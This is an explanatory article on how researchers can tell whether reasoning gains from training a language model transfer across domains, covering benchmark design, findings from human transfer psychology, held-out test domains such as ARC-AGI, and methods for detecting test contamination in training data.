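# Measuring whether a reasoning skill is domain-general or domain-specific

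## What it means for a reasoning skill to be general

Developers can further train a language model, a computer program that produces text, to reason better about a subject. A domain is a family of tasks that share a subject or a kind of reasoning, such as mathematics, law or physical reasoning. A reasoning skill is domain-specific if it helps in one domain and domain-general if it helps in many. It is hard to tell which kind a skill is, because a model's score in a new domain can improve for several reasons.

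Suppose a developer trains a model on mathematics problems and nothing else. Before the training the model answers 60 percent of a set of contract-law questions correctly; afterwards it answers 66 percent. Any of these could explain the six points:

- The maths practice strengthened a skill that contract law also needs, such as keeping several conditions in mind and working out which of them apply.
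- It strengthened a useful surface habit, such as reading the question to the end or writing longer answers.
- The training data contained the law questions, or close equivalents of them, which researchers call contamination.
- The model became more familiar with the format of the test, for instance with putting its final choice where the scoring program looks for it.
- Chance. If the test has 100 questions, six points are six questions, and a second run might lose them again.

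Only a shared skill would justify the claim that the model now reasons better in general. The gain can also have more than one cause. A six-point gain could include two points from one cause and four from another, and the total would not show how much each contributed.

### Training stages and benchmarks

Developers build a language model in stages. They first train it on a vast amount of text to predict the next word, or piece of a word, which produces a base model. Rothschild (2025), in *Language and Thought*, points out that few people in the mid-2010s guessed that a system trained on such a simple task would end up writing and reasoning about almost any topic.

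A base model only continues text, so developers then teach it to answer. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model imitates worked answers written by people or another model. The next stage is often preference tuning, in which a second model, trained to predict what people like, grades the answers. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which comes after that, a program grades them instead. Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, a handbook on this kind of training, describes the three stages as teaching form, taste and judgment, respectively.

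RLVR works by trial and error. The model writes several attempts at a problem, a program marks each one, and the training algorithm makes attempts like the successful ones more likely. The marking can be as simple as it was in *Breaking Barriers* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), where a maths answer got one point if it was equivalent to the correct answer and zero otherwise, and code got its point only if it passed every test. Nobody has to supply a worked solution. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026), which documents a model trained with SFT and then RLVR, gives another reason for the choice. Because every problem had an unambiguous check, the developers did not have to train a grading model, whose errors could obscure the training signal.

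Easy checks of this sort are much more common for mathematics and code than for legal advice. Developers therefore do a lot of their training where checking is easy, so it matters in practice whether the benefit reaches other domains. Transfer is a change in performance on one domain (the target) caused by training on a different domain (the source).

Researchers measure performance with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with a rule for scoring the answers. The score is usually the percentage correct. GSM8K and MATH-500 contain mathematics problems, LegalBench contains legal problems, and MedQA contains medical ones. Each benchmark is a sample of its domain, so a model can improve on a legal or medical benchmark in ways that would not help a lawyer or doctor.

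### Experiments close to the contract-law example

Hu and colleagues ran nearly the same experiment. They trained a small Qwen model with RLVR on 40,000 maths problems and tested it on 16 benchmarks. Its LegalBench score went from 58.6 to 58.5 percent. When they repeated the maths training with a small Llama model, its LegalBench score also barely changed (58.7 to 58.5 percent), but its MedQA score rose from 20 to 54 percent.

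The Llama model's score of 20 percent on the medical test is near what blind guessing gives on a multiple-choice test, so the model may have been failing for some reason other than weak medical reasoning, and the maths training may have removed that obstacle. The flat law score is only weak evidence that nothing transferred, because LegalBench scores hardly change among models this small, whatever their training. In this part of their work, Hu and colleagues trained ten models from two model families, some on maths and others on code or general knowledge. All ten, and both starting models, scored between 58.0 and 59.1 on LegalBench. The benchmark can distinguish strong models from weak ones, since stronger models in the same paper reach 82 percent.

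*QUBRIC* (2026) uses PLawBench, a benchmark of legal practice, to test two models whose RLVR training was only on maths. The SFT model scored 54.0, as did the maths model trained with a penalty for long answers. The other maths model scored 51.0. Each result comes from a single run, so the three-point difference between the maths models could be due to the penalty or to noise.

*Recursive Reward Improvement via Adversarial Meta-Prompt Evolution* (2026) reports that a model trained on medical tasks gained 5.6 points on the legal questions of PRBench Hard, a benchmark of professional work, and 6.6 points over the whole benchmark. A second model, also trained on medicine with the same task description but a less refined reward, gained only 1.2 points overall. The transfer depended heavily on how the reward was built, which would be unexpected if the models were simply applying what they had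 learned about medicine to law.

In the reverse case, *LegalOne* (2026), which presents a family of legal models, used only legal data in the reinforcement learning stage and reports an unexpected improvement in general reasoning scores. It credits the strict multi-step logic that legal problems share with other subjects. That may be right, but scores could also rise because the model had picked up a habit. *D-COT* (2026) describes such a habit. Training on cybersecurity incidents and supply-chain logistics improved results on graduate-level science questions that had almost nothing in common with the training data. The paper's explanation is that the models learned to work in an orderly way and stopped overthinking, which it defines as wavering and recalculating after they already had the answer. Such a gain is real and carries over to other domains, but whether it counts as better reasoning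 depends partly on the definition.

Format can account for much larger gains. In *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026), the starting model solved 13 percent of MATH-500, largely because it did not follow the answer template, and SFT on different material raised its score to 55 percent. Because format effects can be this large, the position paper *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) seems right to treat "reasoning" gains as provisional until controls are in place.

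### Three meanings of "domain-general"

Even with the controls in place, people use "domain-general" for three different findings.

One is that training gains travel between domains, which is transfer in the sense above. It need not run both ways. In *When Domains Interact* (2026), training a small base model on any one of four domains raised its MATH-500 score by roughly 20 points, whereas its logic and puzzle scores barely moved unless the training itself contained logic or puzzles. (A similar rise from such different material is a little suspicious in a base model, which may still be learning how to present an answer.)

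A reasoning skill can also be general in the sense that the model uses the same internal mechanism for it in several domains. Evidence for this comes from examining the model's internals. *From Outcome to Representation* (2026) locates components that matter for maths problems and finds that intervening on them directly also affects how the model handles coding and commonsense questions.

The last is a pattern across many models, in which a model that scores high in one domain tends to score high in the others. *LLM Benchmarking via Representation Multi-task Learning* (2026) finds that performance is highly correlated across subjects, though more so for some than for others. Statisticians summarise such a pattern with a general factor, a single dimension that accounts for much of the variation, but this does not identify the cause. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) warns that raw correlations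 between commonsense tests may reflect broad model capability rather than commonsense skill in particular, and adjusts for model size, model family and scores on unrelated tests before interpreting the correlations.

Models' scores in two subjects can correlate perfectly even when there is no transfer between the subjects. Suppose one batch of maths practice adds one point to a model's maths score and nothing to its law score, and law practice likewise helps only law. Three developers give their models 20, 40 and 60 batches of each, so the models score 20, 40 and 60 in both subjects. The scores correlate perfectly because some developers trained their models more in both subjects.

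Now change the rule, so that each batch also adds a fifth of a point to the other subject. Every developer has 100 batches to spend, and they divide them differently:

| Maths batches | Law batches | Maths score | Law score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 20 | 84 | 36 |
| 50 | 50 | 60 | 60 |
| 20 | 80 | 36 | 84 |

Practice in either subject helps the other, and yet across the three models the scores run in exactly opposite directions.

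A shared mechanism can also exist without transfer. A model might use the same internal units to track which condition belongs to which person in both word problems and contracts. Disabling those units would lower its scores on both. But if the units already worked well before the model was trained on maths, and that training improved only its algebra, only its maths score would rise.

Rothschild uses "domain-general reasoning" in another sense, taken from cognitive psychology, to mean the ability to combine information from many domains in a single inference. For example, someone might use facts about both physics and people's intentions to predict what will happen next. A model could be good at this even if practice in maths did not improve its reasoning in law.

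### Identical elements

Psychologists asked the same question about people long before there were models. Thorndike and Woodworth (1901), in *The Influence of Improvement in One Mental Function*, doubted an assumption behind much schooling, that practice at one task improves general abilities such as attention and accuracy. They tested several abilities, trained one, and tested again, which is still the basic method.

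In one experiment, six people estimated the areas of paper shapes by eye. They then practised on rectangles, making a thousand or more guesses and checking the true area after each one, and retook the original test. Thorndike and Woodworth report each person's error after practice as a proportion of their error before. The median proportion is about 0.52 for rectangles like those in the practice set, so errors roughly halved. It is about 0.79 for triangles, circles and irregular shapes of similar size, and two people got worse on these. The group was very small and individual results varied widely, but the smaller improvement on other shapes is hard to reconcile with a general ability to judge areas.

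Thorndike and Woodworth concluded that practice probably spreads only where the two tasks contain "identical elements". Such an element can be as simple as a habit of correcting for a constant bias in one's guesses, which works for any shape. They use this habit to explain why one participant's error on the new shapes fell to 0.19 of its former level, a bigger improvement than the same person made on rectangles. From the scores alone, the improvement would look like a large transfer of skill at judging areas.

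In another experiment, five people practised marking every word on a page that contained both *e* and *s*, and took tests with other letter pairs before and after. This time a comparison group of eight people took three of the tests twice with no practice in between. They were 5 to 14 percent quicker the second time but missed more words, so part of any speed gain in the trained group could come from having seen the test before. The trained group's accuracy tended to improve most on tests that shared something concrete with the practice task, such as the letter *s* or the width of the column.

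The theory's weakness is that almost any two tasks share some element if one looks for it afterwards, so it predicts something only when the experimenter names the elements in advance. Thorndike and Woodworth were right that two abilities can correlate without training in one having improved the other, since people may be born with a talent for both. But they were wrong to add that a lack of correlation means training in one does not improve the other, and the table above is a counterexample.

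### Having a skill and using it

Gick and Holyoak (1980), in *Analogical Problem Solving*, found a different obstacle. They gave students a problem about a patient with a stomach tumour. A ray strong enough to destroy the tumour also destroys the healthy tissue it passes through, and a weaker ray affects neither. The solution is to aim several weak rays from different directions so that they meet at the tumour. Some students first read a story about a general who wants to take a fortress. A large force would set off the mines on the roads, so he splits his army into small groups and sends each down a different road so that they arrive together.

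Of the 47 students who read the fortress story and were told it might help, 76 percent found the converging-rays solution, compared with 8 percent of the 50 who read no story. So people can apply a solution from warfare to medicine. In a later experiment, students memorised the fortress story and two irrelevant ones for what they believed was a memory study, then received the tumour problem. Of the 12 who were told that one of the stories might contain a hint, 11 solved it (92 percent), compared with 3 of the 15 who were told nothing (20 percent). Two of those three gave only part of the solution and said they had not considered the stories. Both groups recalled about the same amount of the fortress story, so memory does not explain the difference.

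The gap narrowed when students read the fortress story without the distracting ones. Of 37 students, 43 percent solved the problem before any hint and 76 percent had solved it after the hint, compared with one person in ten in a control group that read an unrelated story. Pedone et al. (2001) put the typical success rates in this research at about 10 percent with no story and 30 percent with a very dissimilar story and no hint, with roughly another 50 percent of people succeeding once they get the hint. Bauernschmidt has since replicated the benefit of the hint in *Analogical problem solving and prospective memory*.

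Gick and Holyoak thought the main difficulty in their experiments was noticing that the story was relevant. Surface similarity strongly affects whether people notice. Catrambone and Holyoak (1989) report that unprompted transfer is much rarer when the two problems come from different domains and look different. Unprompted transfer can also be fragile. Needham and Begg (1991) recount that reading two example stories instead of one produced it reliably in one study, but not in another, where a new experimenter handed out the tumour problem in a different ink and typeface.

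Most of these students could use the converging solution, but a test without a hint would have suggested that they couldn't. Similarly, a language model that trains on maths and shows no gain in law may have learned nothing useful for law, or it may have learned a useful method that it doesn't apply to questions that look like law. An experimenter can check which is true by asking the law questions twice, with and without a prompt that points to the method.

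The same distinction makes a gain harder to interpret. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, note that reinforcement learning may teach a model new ways to reason or may make it more likely to use ways it already had. They compared the solution strategies of a Qwen model before and after maths training, with 16 answers to each of 240 questions. The average number of distinct strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66, which suggests that the training mostly made the model favour strategies it already had. But 12.7 percent of the trained model's answers used a strategy that appeared in none of the starting model's 16 answers to that question. Those strategies could be new, or too rare to turn up in 16 tries.

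### Why people who assess AI risk ask

Nobody can test a model on every job it might do, so developers train heavily on maths and code, then check a limited list of other abilities before release. If reasoning skill is general, that training may also have made the model better at things not on the list, including harmful ones, and an evaluator who looks only at the trained domains will miss this. If the skill is mostly specific, a high maths score is poor evidence of competence elsewhere, whether useful or harmful. Interconnects' *Why reasoning models will generalize* predicted that the gains would spread well beyond maths and code, because the training teaches a model to spend more computation on harder problems, and expected ample evidence by the end of 2025. The evidence since then has been more mixed. Cheng and colleagues trained a Qwen model and a Gemma model on the same 48,000 maths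 problems. Both improved at maths, but on many other tasks one improved while the other got worse.

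## Choosing the skill, the domains and the tests

To make a claim that an experiment could refute, a researcher has to decide beforehand which skill should improve, and which test scores should and should not change as a result. The claim that maths training improves reasoning in general is hard to refute because almost any result fits it. If a model's score rises in law, or only in physics, the researcher can count that as transfer, and if no score rises, the researcher can say the tests may have been too hard.

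Take the contract-law example again, and suppose the researcher thinks that maths word problems teach a model to work out which of several conditions apply to a case. She could pick three tests, all of them multiple-choice:

- Timetable puzzles, in which each worker has rules about when they can work. These are the near target, because they look a lot like the training problems.
- Contract questions, each of which includes the contract and asks whether one party may cancel it. These are the far target.
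- Questions about legal facts, such as which court hears a certain kind of case. A model that doesn't know the answer can't work it out, so better reasoning should not help.

The legal facts serve as a control benchmark, one whose expected result separates one explanation from another. Different causes would leave different patterns:

| What the training changed | Timetable puzzles | Contract questions | Legal facts |
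|---|---|---|---|
| The model tracks conditions better | Up | Up | Flat |
| The model is better at algebra only | Flat | Flat | Flat |
| The model is used to multiple-choice tests | Up | Up | Up |
| The model has seen the contract questions | Flat | Up | Flat |

A flat control score is informative only if the score could have risen. If the starting model already knew nearly all the legal facts, the score would stay flat whatever the cause.

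Even the predicted pattern would not prove the claim, because a model that had only learned to write longer answers could also improve on timetables and contracts but not on legal facts. The researcher could check this by training a second copy of the model to write equally long answers about something unrelated, then comparing the two copies' contract scores.

She should also write down how large a change she expects, for example at least four points on contracts and less than one on legal facts. With enough benchmarks, scores on a few will rise by chance, and it is easy to think of a shared skill afterwards that would seem to explain the gains. This was the weakness of Thorndike and Woodworth's theory of identical elements.

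### Where one domain ends and another begins

Whether a gain counts as transfer depends on how the researcher groups the tests. Suppose that maths training changes a model's scores on four tests as follows:

| | Calculation | Interpretation | Average by subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics | +8 | 0 | +4 |
| Law | +6 | 0 | +3 |
| Average by structure | +7 | 0 | |

Grouping the tests by subject would show that maths training helps with both physics and law, while grouping them by the structure of the reasoning would show that it improves calculation but not interpretation. The second grouping is more useful here because it lets us predict which new law questions the model would do better on. A researcher whose only law test was about calculating tax would miss the difference between calculation and interpretation.

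Published studies divide domains differently. In *Reasoning Gym*, Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues (2025) report a 29-point gain in algebra after training on algorithm puzzles and count it as transfer between domains. Hu and colleagues instead group maths and code as structured reasoning, in contrast to unstructured domains such as law.

Another option is to group tasks by the brain network they engage in people. Arithmetic, logic problems and reading computer code largely engage one network, while working out what someone else believes engages a different one. This grouping has the advantage that the researcher can't adjust it to suit a model's scores, but it may not apply to models.

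Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, show that a category of human skill can fail to fit language models. In their test of working memory, the player searches boxes for hidden tokens and loses marks for pointless searches. People scored 0.90 out of 1, and 0.98 when they had a record of their earlier moves, so remembering was most of their difficulty. The models always had the record, yet several scored near zero on the hard version with pictures. In one comparison, GPT-5's score rose from 0.63 to 0.99 when it also received a text description of what the picture already showed, which suggests that the test partly measured how well these models handle pictures.

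No single grouping suits every purpose. If researchers cross two groupings, as in the table above, and publish the score for each test, readers can regroup the results themselves.

### How far a far target is

Psychologists argued for a century about whether people show far transfer. Barnett and Ceci (2002), in *When and where do we apply what we learn?*, blamed the lack of progress on researchers who compared very different kinds of transfer as if they were the same. The problem persisted. Dinsmore and colleagues (2014) describe a review of studies from 2003 to 2009 which found that many never defined transfer.

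Barnett and Ceci proposed describing each study along nine dimensions. Three concern the content of what transfers: the kind of skill (such as a fixed procedure or a general principle), the kind of improvement (speed, accuracy or a better choice of approach), and how much the learner has to remember without prompting. The hint in Gick and Holyoak's experiments reduced the memory demand because students no longer had to notice that the story was relevant.

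The other six dimensions concern context. They need some translation for a language model, which has no location and does not forget just because time passes. For a model trained on typed maths problems, they might look like this:

| Dimension | Near target | Far target |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge domain | Physics problems | Contract law |
| Physical context | The same testing software | A law firm's document system |
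| Time | Straight after the maths training | After further training on other material |
| Purpose | Exam questions | A client's request for advice |
| Social context | The model answers alone | The model negotiates with several people |
| Modality | Typed text | A photograph of a contract |

A typed law test given straight after maths training is far from the training in knowledge domain but near it in the other five respects. LegalBench and MedQA are tests of this kind, so even a clear gain on them would not show whether the model had become better at advising a client or treating a patient.

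Small changes along a dimension can also affect accuracy. Haznitrama and colleagues gave models the same text puzzles with and without a list of possible answers. Without the list, GPT-5's accuracy rose from 54 to 60.5 percent, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 56 to 38.5 percent.

Barnett and Ceci concluded that estimating one overall size for far transfer is a mistake. The same objection applies to averaging a model's gains over a dozen unrelated benchmarks. A researcher also can't measure the distance of transfer just by counting the dimensions on which training and test are far apart, since nobody has shown that a step on one dimension is as large as a step on another.

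### Separating reasoning from knowledge

A far target usually requires new facts as well as reasoning. A model that reasons well may still choose the wrong drug because it has never learned about the right one. Researchers can deal with this by putting the necessary facts in the question, or by scoring knowledge and reasoning separately.

*KOR-Bench* (Ma, Du and colleagues, 2024) supplies the facts in the question. It has 125 sets of rules, written to be absent from ordinary training data, with ten questions on each. Some rules define new mathematical symbols or ciphers, and others describe fictional worlds. One question asks for the most reliable way to preserve food for long periods. Refrigeration is among the options, but the correct answer is Iceburst Stone, an extremely cold material, because the rules describe a world that has this material and lacks modern refrigeration.

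To check that the questions depended on the rules, Ma and colleagues also asked them without the rules. The accuracy of GPT-4o, a leading model at the time, fell from 58 to 13 percent. On the fictional worlds it fell from 92 to 9 percent, and the model gave the real-world answer 82 percent of the time. On the puzzles, however, it fell only from 17 to 13 percent. GPT-4o's low puzzle score is therefore weak evidence about its ability to apply new rules, since having the rules hardly helped.

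Questions that supply their own rules can still require other knowledge. One puzzle asks for the smallest number of steps from HEAD to TALE, changing one letter at a time and making a valid word at each step. The official answer is five, but a model that knew the old verb *hele*, meaning to hide, could do it in four (head, held, hele, hale, tale). The new mathematical symbols stand for combinations of ordinary operations, so a model that improved on those questions after maths training might just have become better at arithmetic.

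*Knowledge or Reasoning?* (2025) scores a model's knowledge and reasoning separately. GPT-4o first splits the model's written reasoning into steps. For medical questions, it then checks the fact used in each step against a collection of textbooks. The Knowledge Index is the share of steps whose facts agree with the textbooks.

The reasoning score, Information Gain, uses a second language model that has had no extra training. After each step, the researchers measure how surprising that model finds the correct answer, a quantity called perplexity. If a step makes the answer less surprising, it has brought the reasoning closer to it. The score is the average fall in perplexity per step:

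$$\text{Information Gain} = \frac{(P_0-P_1)+(P_1-P_2)+\dots+(P_{t-1}-P_t)}{t} = \frac{P_0-P_t}{t}$$

Here $P_0$ is the perplexity before the first step and $P_t$ the perplexity after the last of $t$ steps. The values in between cancel, so the score depends only on $P_0$, $P_t$ and $t$. If perplexity falls from 9 to 1, an answer with four steps scores 2 and an answer with eight steps scores 1, even if both are equally sound. *Knowledge or Reasoning?* reports that SFT lowered Information Gain by 39 percent on average and describes this as a loss of reasoning quality. It also reports that SFT made the models add redundant steps, which would lower the score by itself.

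The main experiment gave the same medical training to two seven-billion-parameter models. One was a general Qwen base model, and the other, Qwen-R1, had already been trained on worked answers by DeepSeek-R1, mostly about maths and code. If reasoning practice carried over to medicine, Qwen-R1 should have had an advantage. After SFT it averaged 38 percent on five medical benchmarks, against 53 percent for the general model. Its Knowledge Index was also lower (56 against 63), while its Information Gain was only slightly lower (2.25 against 2.35).

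This fits the paper's view that Qwen-R1 lacked medical knowledge more than reasoning ability. But the comparison does not isolate the effect of the reasoning practice. According to the model card, DeepSeek built Qwen-R1 from a version of Qwen specialised for maths, so the two models may have differed in medical knowledge before the practice began.

The Knowledge Index also measures something narrower than what a model knows. Reinforcement learning raised the general model's index from 50 to 60, even though the training data contained only questions and final answers. The paper suggests that the model learned to avoid lines of reasoning that contained false facts. The model presumably already knew many of the right facts.

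### Questions the model has not practised

A model can also do well on a test because it was trained on very similar questions. Researchers have several ways to make questions that are new to the model.

The easiest way to produce test problems is to have a program generate them. *Reasoning Gym* contains more than 100 such programs, and the simplest tasks include spelling a word such as "lantern" backwards. A researcher can make the tasks harder, for example by using longer words or adding nodes to a graph, to see whether a skill holds up beyond the easy cases. It often doesn't. DeepSeek-R1's accuracy on code tasks fell by 62 points when Stojanovski and colleagues moved from easy to hard settings.

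Generated questions rule out memorised answers, at least when there are too many possible questions to memorise, but a model may still have been trained on the same kind of question. *Reasoning Gym* is a library for training models, so a later model may have been trained on huge numbers of examples from the same programs that an evaluator uses to test it.

Another method is to change the rules of a familiar task. In ordinary arithmetic 36 + 27 is 63, but in base 9, where a column carries at nine instead of ten, it is 64. A model that has only memorised the usual procedure will get this wrong. *Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) made such "counterfactual" tasks well known. The models of the time could do some of them, but did clearly worse than on the familiar versions.

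A model can show a drop like that even when it understands the new rule, because an old habit can interfere. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) changed single words in everyday problems about cause and effect so that a different answer became correct, and found that people and models failed in similar ways. In one problem, both tended to miss that the soup gets colder. When the researchers repeated questions that people had got wrong, accuracy on the two attempts correlated at 0.60, so the errors were not just lapses of attention. Since people make these errors too, a drop under changed rules does not prove that a model cannot reason.

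Evaluators can also keep replacing the questions. LiveCodeBench collects programming contest problems along with their publication dates, so an evaluator can use only those published after a model's training data ends. A contest problem might ask for a program that finds the fewest rooms needed for a list of overlapping meetings. The model can't have seen a problem published after its training data ends, but it may have seen many older problems with the same solution. New questions may also be easier or harder than the ones they replace, so the evaluator should also give them to an older model.

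Another approach is to ask several close variants of one question. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) contains 136 families of four questions that most people find easy. One question is about a picture of coffee mugs: how many of those in front have no steam rising from them? Variants change details such as names, clause order or picture layout, but keep the task and its difficulty the same. Each model tried every question six times.

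The five best models answered 96 to 98 percent of questions correctly on a single try. Kelly and colleagues then estimated how often a model would answer all four questions in a family correctly on four tries each, or sixteen tries in all. These five models averaged 85.8 percent. If every try had an independent 3 percent chance of failing, the average would be only about 61 percent (0.97^16). It is higher because the errors cluster on particular questions.

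Errors do not cluster much by family. Among the twelve best models, between 61 and 85 percent of the families with any error had errors on only one of their four questions. A model that lacked the skill would tend to fail all four. One wording is therefore a poor measure of a skill in a transfer study, and a gain on one variant but not on the others in its family is weak evidence that the skill improved.

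Equally difficult variants are hard to write. In one spatial reasoning family, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant. The models got it wrong on 78 of 108 tries but made only 11 errors on the other three variants combined. Kelly and colleagues also kept only questions that at least one model had failed during development, so the scores measure known weaknesses better than everyday reliability. Nearly three quarters of the wrong answers came from misreading pictures, which most people would not call reasoning.

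### When a held-out domain stops being held out

The most ambitious tests are designed to use a kind of problem that no model has been trained on. Similarly, a transfer study needs a held-out domain, which researchers keep out of training so that they can test on it later. The ARC-AGI puzzle series shows how hard it is to keep a domain held out.

The first version, from 2019, uses grids of coloured squares. Each task has its own rule, such as that the inside of every closed shape turns yellow. A few pairs of grids illustrate the rule, and the test-taker has to apply it to a new grid. The organisers kept the official test tasks private. People find the tasks easy. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that two people who tried the private tasks scored 97 and 98 percent.

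Language models did very poorly on these grid puzzles until the end of 2024. Willison (2024) quotes François Chollet, who created the series, announcing that OpenAI's o3 had scored 75.7 percent, compared with 5 percent for GPT-4o earlier that year. OpenAI had trained o3 on the public practice tasks, which the rules allowed. o3 had never seen the private tasks it had to solve in the test, but it had already practised this kind of puzzle.

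*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation's paper on the third version, describes how developers can take this much further without seeing any test questions. A model invents new grid puzzles and solves them, a program checks the solutions, and the developer trains the model on the reasoning that worked. After millions of rounds, the practice puzzles cover the possible rules so densely that a private puzzle will closely resemble some of them, and the model has much less need to work out anything new.

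The Foundation believes that something like this happened to the first two versions, by accident or on purpose. Its evidence includes a passage of reasoning in which Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think treated the number 3 as green and 6 as magenta. Those are the correct colours in ARC-AGI files, but the prompt mentioned neither the colour code nor the benchmark. This is good evidence that the training data contained a lot of ARC-AGI material, though it doesn't show how much of Gemini's score depended on it.

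The third version therefore replaced the grid puzzles with small games. One is a maze with guards and moving patrols. The player gets no instructions and must discover the controls, rules and goal by trying things. To keep the games different, the designers checked whether one program could solve two games and still be less than half as long as two separate programs. If so, the games were probably too similar. The score depends on how many actions a player needs compared with people, who could solve every game.

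ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports that in spring 2026, GPT-5.5 scored 0.43 percent on the benchmark and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18 percent. By early September, GPT-6 Astra had reached 99.9 percent. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that in one set of runs, the model needed fewer actions than the median person on 96 percent of levels.

Astra scored 99.9 percent in a setup that kept its hidden reasoning from one turn to the next and compressed long histories. In the standard setup, where it could carry forward only the notes it wrote, its best score was 62.7 percent. Both setups used the same games, so the test measures both how well a system reasons and how well it preserves its earlier work.

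The *ARC-AGI-3* paper had argued months earlier that reasoning models show limited ability in novel domains. Astra's result counts strongly against this if such games were still novel to it. But we can't tell from the score whether OpenAI trained Astra on thousands of hidden-rule games it made itself, or on none.

Whether a domain is held out therefore depends on a model's whole training history. Suppose a researcher trains a model on maths and then tests it on grid puzzles. Her own training run included no puzzles, but the company that built the starting model may have trained it on millions of them. She can still measure what her maths training added, but she can't conclude that it helped with an unfamiliar kind of problem, because it may only have made the model more likely to use puzzle methods it had already learned.

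She could avoid this by using a starting model whose developers published all of its training data, and searching that data for similar tasks. Otherwise she needs a new kind of task. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper recommends that private test tasks differ in kind from every public example, because publishing even a few examples gives developers a pattern for generating more.

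## Checking whether the model has already seen the test material

Suppose the starting model in the contract-law example had already been trained on web pages containing the test questions and their answers. This would raise its law scores both before and after the maths training, but it could raise the second score more, because training can make a model more likely to give an answer it has memorised. The law score could then rise even if the maths training contained no law questions and did not improve the model's reasoning.

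She can check for a leak in five main ways, which run roughly from weakest to strongest:

| Check | Needs the training data? | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Search for matching strings | Yes | The same problem in different words |
| Search by meaning | Yes | Duplicates outside the part searched |
| Ask the model to finish cut-off questions | No | Anything the model learned but can't recite |
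| Compare scores on older and newer questions | No, only the date they end | New questions that resemble old ones |
| Generate fresh problems | No | Practice on the same kind of problem |

The order is rough because a search by meaning can find leaks that cut-off questions miss. But most researchers can't search the training data. *Language model developers should report train-test overlap* (Zhang, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) examined one leading model from each of 30 developers. Four developers had released their training data, and five others had published figures on how much of the test material their training data contained. The remaining 21 had done neither adequately.

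### Searching the training data

The simplest search looks for strings of text that appear in both the test and the training data. GPT-3's developers looked for runs of 13 words, and GPT-4's for runs of 50 characters.

Training data sometimes contains exact copies of test questions. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) studied Olmo 3, a model whose developers publish its training data. They found that one of its training sets contained exact copies of at least 49.5 percent of ZebraLogic, a logic-puzzle benchmark on which the developers reported results. The developers have since fixed the error.

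String matching misses questions that have been reworded. To find these semantic duplicates, Spiesberger and colleagues turned about 260 gigabytes of Olmo 3's training text into embeddings, lists of numbers that are similar for texts with similar meanings. The text included a 1 percent sample of the data from the first training stage and all the data from the later stages. For each problem in two programming benchmarks, MBPP and CodeForces, they took 100 of the closest matches in each dataset. A language model then judged whether each match posed the same problem, and a stronger model rechecked the matches that the first model accepted.

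One MBPP task is to write a function that flattens a nested list, so that [1, [2, 3]] becomes [1, 2, 3]. The search found a function in the training data that does the same thing with different code. In all, it found at least one semantic duplicate for every MBPP problem and for 76 percent of CodeForces problems. The true CodeForces figure is probably higher, since the search covered only part of the data and the judge missed some duplicates the researchers had labelled by hand.

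But the definition of a duplicate was broad enough to include training items that solve a more general problem or supply the key idea. MBPP consists of simple exercises, and any large collection of Python code will contain a function that flattens a list. A person who learned to program from such a collection would not be cheating on MBPP, but the test would be a poor measure of how they handle unfamiliar problems.

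Spiesberger and colleagues then ran standard filters on the duplicates they had found. The best single filter removed 6.5 percent of the CodeForces duplicates and 0.3 percent of the MBPP duplicates, and all the filters together removed 10.9 and 0.6 percent. The Olmo team had already filtered the data, so the remaining duplicates were partly ones that such filters miss. The same filters would probably do better on raw data, but a developer's statement that it has filtered out the test questions is still weak evidence that no equivalents remain.

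### When the training data are secret

Someone without access to a model's training data can give the model the first part of a test question and see whether it produces the rest. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) did this in *Reasoning or Memorization?* with the Qwen2.5 models, which date from 2024 and which many researchers used for experiments on reasoning. One MATH-500 question begins "For how many positive integers n > 1 is". Given only these words, Qwen2.5-7B supplied the rest, "2^24 a perfect nth power?", and gave the correct answer, 7. Llama3.1-8B made up a different question from the same words.

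The table shows how often two models reproduced the rest of a question exactly when they received the first 60 percent of it:

| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 3.8% |
| AMC (a US maths contest) | 42.2% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 (a harder contest) | 20.0% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% |
| MinervaMath | 0.4% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 version | 0% | 0% |

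The MATH-500 figure is hard to explain except by memorisation. If Qwen were just good at guessing how maths questions end, it should have completed some of the newer questions too.

Wu and colleagues also report that Qwen answered 53.6 percent of the cut-off MATH-500 questions correctly, against 2.4 percent for Llama. This comparison exaggerates the difference, because the same Llama model answered only 1.6 percent correctly when given whole questions. The version of Llama trained further to follow instructions is a fairer comparison. It scored 43.6 percent on whole questions and 15 percent on cut-off ones, so it kept about a third of its score when 40 percent of each question was missing. Qwen scored 72.2 percent on whole questions, so it kept about three quarters.

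A model that can't complete the text of a test question may still have seen it. The base version of Qwen3-8B, from the next generation, completed 32 percent of the MATH-500 questions, but the version with further training completed only 5.8 percent. The further training can't have changed what the model had already been trained on, but it probably made the model less likely to continue a text word for word. Zhang and colleagues add that a developer could deliberately train a model not to reveal its training data.

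Some benchmarks contain a canary string, a unique code that developers can use to filter the test out of training data. If a model can produce the code, it has probably seen the test file. But copies of the questions often circulate without the code, and the code may also appear on web pages that don't include the questions.

Comparing a model's scores on old and new questions can detect memorization even when the model can't recite the questions. Zhang and colleagues recount that someone tested GPT-4 on Codeforces problems, and it solved all ten from before 2021 but none of the more recent ones. Differences in difficulty are unlikely to explain a gap that large.

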